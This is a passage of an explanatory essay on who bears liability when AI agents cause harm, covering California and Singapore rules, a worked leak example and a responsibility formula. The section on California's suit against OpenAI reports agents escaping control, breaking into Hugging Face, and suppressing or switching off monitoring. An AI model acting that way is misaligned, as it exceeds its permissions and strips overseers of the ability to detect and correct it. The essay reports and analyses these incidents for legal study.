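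Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents the law as a simple guardrail. It is narrow, because defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, people in the state were already liable for injuries they caused through a lack of ordinary care. A victim still has to prove that carelessness or have another legal claim.

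Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, launched in January 2026, is voluntary. It recommends that organisations allocate responsibilities among the people and companies involved, have humans approve significant actions at set checkpoints, and log and monitor what agents do. It also recommends giving agents their own identities, but an identity can be tied to a department or a supervising agent instead of a human.

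| Rule | Does it require a log? | Does it require a named human? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems | Someone must oversee a high-risk system, but their name rarely has to be in the log |
| EU product liability directive | No, but withholding evidence counts against the manufacturer | No |
| California section 1714.46 | No | No |
| Singapore's framework | Recommended | Recommended for oversight and approvals |

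None of these rules requires the full chain that Kühlewind and Birkholz want to record. A company could comply with all of them and still be unable to show which employee's request led to the leak.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also allows for up to 100 defendants the state has not yet named, as is common in California lawsuits. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards.

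The state relies on two long-standing laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law lets the authorities act against interference with rights that a community shares. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the state's argument that although the technology may be new, the state's laws against deceptive and harmful business conduct are not. The state doesn't sue under the ban on blaming an autonomous AI, because that ban gives nobody a right to sue. In the complaint, however, it still rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and at one point calls the break-in "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face".

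Attribution is the easy part of the state's case, because OpenAI has admitted that the agents were its own. It has also told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The gap looks bad for OpenAI, though the two counts may define an incident differently.

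The harder question is what OpenAI's staff knew and when. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes the state's use of an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. The disclosure might show that OpenAI's supervision was weak in general, but it's less useful for proving what anyone should have noticed in June. The alert that staff traced to the evaluation on 27 June seems more important.

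The complaint's account of the discovery is also open to challenge. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI's August report says that its staff found the Hugging Face credentials first and then phoned Hugging Face. Emails and incident records from that week could settle this, but OpenAI holds them. The state complains that its subpoenas produced little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

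OpenAI disputes that it has something to hide. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents, alleging deception and recklessness* (Smalley, 2026) reports a statement in which the company points out that it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. OpenAI also thinks California is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

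The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court found that each of the two named defendants committed one violation for each of the 80 losses of control, the total would be only $400,000 at most. The court might also count misleading statements to customers separately, which could make the total much higher. Even so, OpenAI probably has more to fear from the state's other demands, which include court orders to change how it tests models and to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

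### Who should pay first?

Suppose the leak in the invoice case costs one customer $10,000. Someone has to pay, and who pays will affect how people use agents in future.

If users had to pay for the harm, they would word their requests more carefully and check more of the results. But the employee never saw the attachment and had no control over what the agent could open. Making the user pay would be fairer when someone runs an agent on their own laptop, because that person is both the user and the deployer.

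A deployer that had to pay would have good reason to restrict the agent's access, require approval for risky emails and buy insurance. The best objection to making the deployer pay is that it can't inspect or retrain the model. If the deployer always pays, the model provider has less reason to fix a fault that costs only its customers money. The deployer could try to recover the loss from the provider, but small companies usually have to accept the provider's standard terms, which may rule this out.

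The gateway that admitted the agent could also be held responsible, as the market access rule makes a broker responsible for the orders it lets through. Here the gateway is the email service. If liable, it would probably require operators to be verified and limit what their agents could send. But it can't tell a confidential customer list from a price list without reading everyone's attachments, and it might refuse agents from small or unknown operators to be safe. Gateway liability makes more sense for payments, where a bank can at least judge the amount and the recipient.

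The last option is to make whoever can't produce the required record strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. Suppose the employer's log would prove that the employer was careless and owes the customer the $10,000. Losing the log would save the employer $9,000 if the only penalty were a $1,000 fine, but nothing if a missing log made the employer liable for the full $10,000.

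This rule could be harsh on people who are merely disorganised. A charity whose hard drive crashed might have to pay for a leak its agent had nothing to do with. Companies would also record as much as possible about their users, just in case. Both problems are smaller if the customer first has to show that the leak came from the defendant's systems, the law requires only a few specific records, and the defendant can use other evidence to clear itself. The rule would then work much like the presumption in the EU directive, though it still wouldn't help anyone who can't find the operator.

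All of this becomes harder when several companies' agents work together. Srinivasan points out that product liability law assumes that a manufacturer chose the parts of its product in advance, whereas one agent may choose another in the middle of a task. California's ban on the autonomy defence doesn't settle which of the companies should pay either. Srinivasan suggests three rules that legislators could consider:

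- **Proportional fault.** Each company pays its own share. If one company is 40% at fault and bankrupt, the customer gets only $6,000.
- **Joint and several liability.** The customer can collect the full $10,000 from any company at fault, which then has to recover what it can from the others. This protects the customer, but a company that was 5% at fault could end up paying everything.
- **A rebuttable presumption.** The developer of the agent that coordinated the others is primarily responsible unless it shows otherwise. That developer may never have heard of the other agents, although it could have limited which ones its software was able to call.

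For the leaked list, it seems best for the employer to compensate the customer first, because the customer can easily identify the employer and the employer decided what the agent could open. The employer could then make claims against the connector's developer and the model provider. Any missing record would count against whoever should have kept it.

### Computing shares of responsibility

If the companies have to divide the $10,000 between them, they need some way to set the shares. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose calculating them from provenance records. They begin with each party's causal contribution, κ (kappa):

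```
κ(p) = Pr[harm | what happened]
       - Pr[harm | the same, with p's decisions neutralised]
```

A party's share of responsibility is proportional to κ(p) × F(p). F(p) is 1 if a reasonably informed actor in that party's role would have foreseen the harm, and 0 otherwise. The parties' shares and a remainder must add up to 1. The remainder is assigned to institutions, such as regulators and certification bodies, that could have closed the gap and didn't.

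Take two causes of the leak, the employer's open drive and the connector's missing confirmation step. Investigators rerun the task 100 times in each of three versions, with these invented results:

| Version | Leaks in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 40 |
| Drive access limited to the right customer's folder | 0 |
| Connector asks a human to confirm attachments | 10 |

The employer's κ is 0.40 - 0 = 0.40, and the connector developer's is 0.40 - 0.10 = 0.30. These add up to 0.70, more than the original 0.40, because the two precautions would have prevented some of the same leaks. If both parties should have foreseen the danger and institutions get no share, the employer bears 0.40/0.70, or 57%, and the developer bears 43%.

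But the formula doesn't determine what share institutions should get. If they get 20%, the employer's share falls to 46% and the developer's to 34%, and the new split still satisfies the equations. If the developer could not have foreseen the leak, its share is zero. The employer might then bear the whole loss, or the developer's 43% might go to institutions, which may have no duty to pay the customer.

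The formula works less well for the employee. Without the employee's request there would have been no leak, so the employee's κ is also 0.40. If the employee should have foreseen that agents sometimes attach the wrong file, the formula assigns 36% each to the employee and the employer, and 27% to the developer. That can't be right when the employee only asked for a payment reminder.

Hu and colleagues could answer that neutralising a decision should leave the person's role intact. An employee in accounts still has to chase invoices, so the actual request should be compared with a reasonable one. If the actual request was reasonable, κ is zero. I think this is right, but it uses a judgement about what the employee ought to have done to calculate the causal share, so the calculation can't then be the basis for that judgement.

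Cause and blame also differ when either of two faults would be enough to cause the harm. Suppose the list was on the shared drive and also in a sales database run by another company, and the agent would have found it in either one if it couldn't open the other. Closing only one source would still leave 40 leaks in 100 runs, so each company has a κ of zero. The NESS test avoids this mistake because each source left open belongs to a set of conditions that was sufficient without the other. The Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a party's contribution over every order in which the parties could join, would give each company 0.20.

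The formula also does not include intention. An employee who carefully words a request so that it leaks the list can have the same κ as one who words it badly by accident, and both may have foreseen the harm.

Hu and colleagues try to include more than causes. They propose scoring each party on several dimensions, such as law, professional duty and industry standards, and combining the scores using weights agreed before deployment. They accept that people will disagree about the weights, but argue that the disagreement will at least be in the open. This openness is an advantage over a judge's unexplained 60/40 split. But companies with more bargaining power may set the weights, and a victim has no say in a contract between an employer and its suppliers.

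Hu and colleagues trained monitors to predict from the early steps of a run whether an agent would fail, and the monitors did much better than chance on four sets of test tasks. These experiments don't measure anyone's responsibility. In one example, the monitor flags a badly chosen search as a warning sign and estimates a 51% risk of failure, but it is the researchers who attribute the search to the developer who had not specified its boundaries. A warning sign in an agent's log may predict a failure without causing it.

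Reruns like those in the table could still help in a dispute between the employer and the connector's developer. They would show that the confirmation step would have prevented three quarters of the leaks, and a court could weigh that along with the contract and what each company knew.

### The nearest human

Porter and colleagues warn that blaming the person closest to the machine when something goes wrong can make a scapegoat of someone who had little control over the system, and reduce the pressure on those who had more. They cite concerns about this in healthcare, defence and the car industry. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

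In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its backup driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators criticised the driver, but also Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Watching the road was the driver's job, so this wasn't pure scapegoating, but no one else faced criminal charges.

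Tracing could make this problem worse for people who use agents at work, since the delegation chain leads to an employee and not to the manager who opened the drive or the executive who cut the security budget. California's new law may not protect the employee either, because it prevents a company from blaming its AI but lets the company present evidence that any other person was at fault.

Human approval can have the same effect. Suppose the company makes the employee approve all 200 emails its agents send each day. At 15 seconds each, this takes 50 minutes, and few people would open every attachment. If the customer list goes out anyway, the log records that the employee approved it. Under the formula from Hu and colleagues, a user's responsibility depends partly on whether someone disclosed the risk beforehand, so a company might try to shift the blame with a pop-up warning that everyone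 dismisses.

An approval record should show what the approver could see, how long they had to decide and whether they could realistically have refused. If the approval screen didn't display the attachment, the employee's click is stronger evidence of the company's fault than of the employee's. The company should also keep dated records of who granted the agent's access, who chose the connector and who decided how many emails one person would check.
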